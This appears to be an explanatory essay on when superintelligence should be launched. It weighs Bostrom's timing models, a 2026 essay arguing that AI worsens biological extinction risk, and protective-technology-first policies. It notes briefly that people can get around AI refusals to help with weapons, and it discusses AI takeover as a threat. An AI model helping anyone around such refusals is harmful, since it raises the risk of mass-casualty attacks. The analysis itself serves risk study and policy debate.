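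None of this is a strong argument for hurrying to build superintelligence. The favourable result applies to all technologies advancing together, and AI is only one of them. Building a superintelligence is also more like a dangerous invention than a dangerous condition, and the effect of speed is unclear for dangerous inventions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

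### What Bostrom's paper optimises

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most years of life, adjusted for quality. He had also planned to analyse which date gives humanity the best chance of surviving, but he left that for future work that he admits "might never get done".

His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, which would raise this to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as

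(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. This model offers a choice only between launching now and never launching, so his later ones allow people to wait while AI becomes safer.

In those models, most of the harm from waiting is ordinary death. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, about 75 times Ord's rate for engineered pandemics and more than three times Alexander's figure. The danger from weapons therefore has little effect on how long it is best to wait. If the AI risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best choice under Bostrom's basic formula is to launch at once. If research removes 10 per cent a year, it is best to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 19 per cent. Somebody who wanted only to keep humanity in existence, and who put the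 danger from weapons at 0.1 per cent a year, would wait about 120 years at the slower rate of research and 40 at the faster.

The two answers differ greatly because Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to people who haven't been born. As he notes, he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts future generations, if the delays reduce existential risk. The 2026 paper doesn't address whether delay would endanger humanity, so it doesn't support people who cite it to show that delay would.

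Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent". Bostrom favours moving quickly until a superintelligence is ready to launch, but in many of his scenarios he recommends pausing at that point for months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the actual system. He thinks the pause should be shorter if AI is spreading new biological weapons by that time, although doubling everyone's risk of death changes his results only modestly.

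### A century of science in ten years

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues against the idea that AI will rescue humanity. Supporters of that idea often imagine that AI systems will speed up defensive research and refuse to help with weapons. The essayist answers that people can get around the refusals, and that even if one company's model were secure, some competitor's probably wouldn't be.

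But the essayist's main objection would apply even if every AI refused to help. Nobody in 2026, however skilled, knows enough biology to make an airborne disease that kills everyone. Without AI, humanity will probably know enough within a hundred years. If AI packs a hundred years of progress into the next ten, a malicious scientist could have the knowledge by 2036 without asking an AI for help. The essayist sees no way to advance biology while keeping people ignorant of just the dangerous parts.

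The essayist claims that the world of 2036 with AI would be more dangerous than a 2036 in which AI had stopped improving, but not that it would be more dangerous than the world of 2126 without AI. With AI, the high-risk period would also start sooner, and people would have less time to notice dangers and prepare for them.

That claim is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which faster progress can raise this decade's risk and still lower the total. The effect depends on whether protection speeds up as much as the danger does. Suppose the dangerous knowledge is fifty years of ordinary research away, and fitting most buildings with air-cleaning equipment takes thirty years. Without AI, the protection is ready twenty years before the knowledge arrives. If AI makes research ten times as fast and building work no faster, the knowledge arrives in year 5 and the protection in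 year 30, so people are exposed for 25 years. If AI also makes the building work three times as fast, the protection arrives in year 10 and people are exposed for five years.

One reader of the essay objected that it assumes AI speeds up biology but not the means of managing it, and gave computer security as a counterexample. Anthropic's Mythos model can find hidden flaws in software, but if defenders get access even slightly early, they can fix those flaws before attackers find them. Another reader replied that nobody knows whether defence beats attack in biology. That seems right for now, because installing a software update takes much less time than vaccinating people or fitting air filters. The second reader also thought the United States was less prepared for a pandemic than before Covid-19, because public trust and health budgets had fallen.

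The same reader suspected that some people raise biological risk mainly because they already want to ban AI. He guessed that the internet had at least quadrupled the danger from malicious biology, by helping people find instructions, equipment and each other, and said that an argument this broad would also have been a reason to shut the internet down in 1995. His guess has no data behind it, and people's motives for making an argument don't determine whether it is sound. But the comparison shows that proving a technology brings some danger forward isn't enough to justify stopping it, because the size of the danger and the technology's benefits also matter.

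The essayist's own figures are also uncertain. Doing a hundred years of biology in ten would require much faster experiments as well as faster thinking, and animals and cell cultures take time to grow. Slow experiments would hold back both attackers and vaccine makers, so it isn't clear which side they would favour.

### Whether only total control would be enough

The essay's second step is that, in the long term, somebody may build the weapon if people keep learning more biology and remain free to act on it. An AI that reliably prevented this would have to control what people can do, perhaps by doing all the science itself. The essayist thinks such control contradicts the hope that humans will stay in charge. If a government controlled the AI and the AI controlled everyone else, citizens might have a say only when they voted.

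There would also be a dangerous period before any AI could stop every attack, because AI might be good enough to speed up biology years earlier. A shorter period would reduce the danger from AI-assisted biology but increase the danger of an AI takeover, because people would have less time to align or steer the AI.

The rescue argument faces a serious problem if AI raises the risk from weapons before ending it. Suppose that the weapons hazard without AI is 0.1 per cent a year, and that AI raises it to 1 per cent for ten years and then ends it. The risk over those ten years is 9.6 per cent, about the same as over a whole century without AI. People in later centuries would still benefit, but AI would not have made this century safer, even before counting the risk from AI itself.

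The claim that only total control would work is weaker, because people can also make the weapon less effective. Clean air, early detection and good protective equipment do this without anyone watching what biologists do. They needn't be perfect to prevent extinction, because only a viable part of humanity has to survive. The claim would be more plausible if the risk had to be zero, but the hazard never has to reach zero as long as it keeps falling fast enough. Cutting a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year by nine tenths lowers the risk over a century from 9.5 to 1 per cent.

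For the same reason, the essayist is wrong to call the balance between attack and defence irrelevant. Better knowledge may make it possible for somebody to create an extinction-level pathogen, but that balance determines how likely it is.

Narrow defences would do little against mirror life, which one of the essay's readers mentioned, so people would still have to control the few laboratories that could make it. That is much less than controlling everyone, but they may have to control thousands of laboratories if the work becomes easy enough. Narrow defences can probably deal with contagious human diseases for a long time, but the essayist's dilemma remains for any weapon that is easy to make and that no defence can stop.

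### Protective technology first

Bostrom's policy of differential technological development would have protective technologies advance ahead of dangerous ones. McAleese sees it as a way to delay superintelligence without leaving humanity more exposed to other dangerous technologies.

Waiting for superintelligence could work well even if Alexander is right about the danger. Suppose the annual risk from weapons starts at 0.7 per cent and new protections halve it every ten years. The total risk would then stay just under 10 per cent however long AI researchers took. If the annual risk never fell, the total would reach about 50 per cent in the first century.

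AI could help defend against biological weapons without being superintelligent. One reader of the 2026 essay argued that people can choose which kinds of AI to develop, not just whether to accelerate it. Developers could choose data and training that make AI good at detecting new pathogens, and governments could use it to watch for early signs of a biological attack. He conceded that this would probably not give humanity unlimited time. He also found better government surveillance frightening, so he wanted systems that could verifiably do nothing except biological monitoring.

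The greatest difficulty is getting everyone to hold back. A commenter told McAleese that humanity should not create another dangerous technology until it had made the last one safe. McAleese replied that a single optimistic developer could ruin such a plan. If 20 groups can each build a technology and each has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all 20 hold back is 36 per cent.

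In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann called banning technologies "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes him, but adds that even a few years of putting protection first could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world. This is a more modest goal than a permanent ban, and it would require groups to hold back for much less time.

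Protective research can be hard to tell from dangerous research, as with the bird flu experiments. Air filters and protective suits don't have this problem, but they do nothing against an AI that kills by other means.

Efforts to slow AI can backfire as well. Bostrom warns that a pause might push the work into secret or military programmes, or require an enforcement system that drifts towards totalitarianism. He is less worried about a leading company that uses its lead to take more precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the present lead at only a few months, so one company acting alone can't gain much time.

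Several AI developers called in 2026 for the industry to slow its most advanced work. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) says that many of the leading companies want more time for safety measures, and suggests that harms may be harder to reduce once a technology is widely used. A two-year slowdown would add at most about 1.4 percentage points of risk from other causes on Alexander's figure, and about 0.07 on Ord's, so a small benefit would be enough to justify it. People would still have their existing AI systems, though, and any help those systems give to attackers would continue. The two years would do more good if governments also used them to check DNA orders and improve the air in public buildings.
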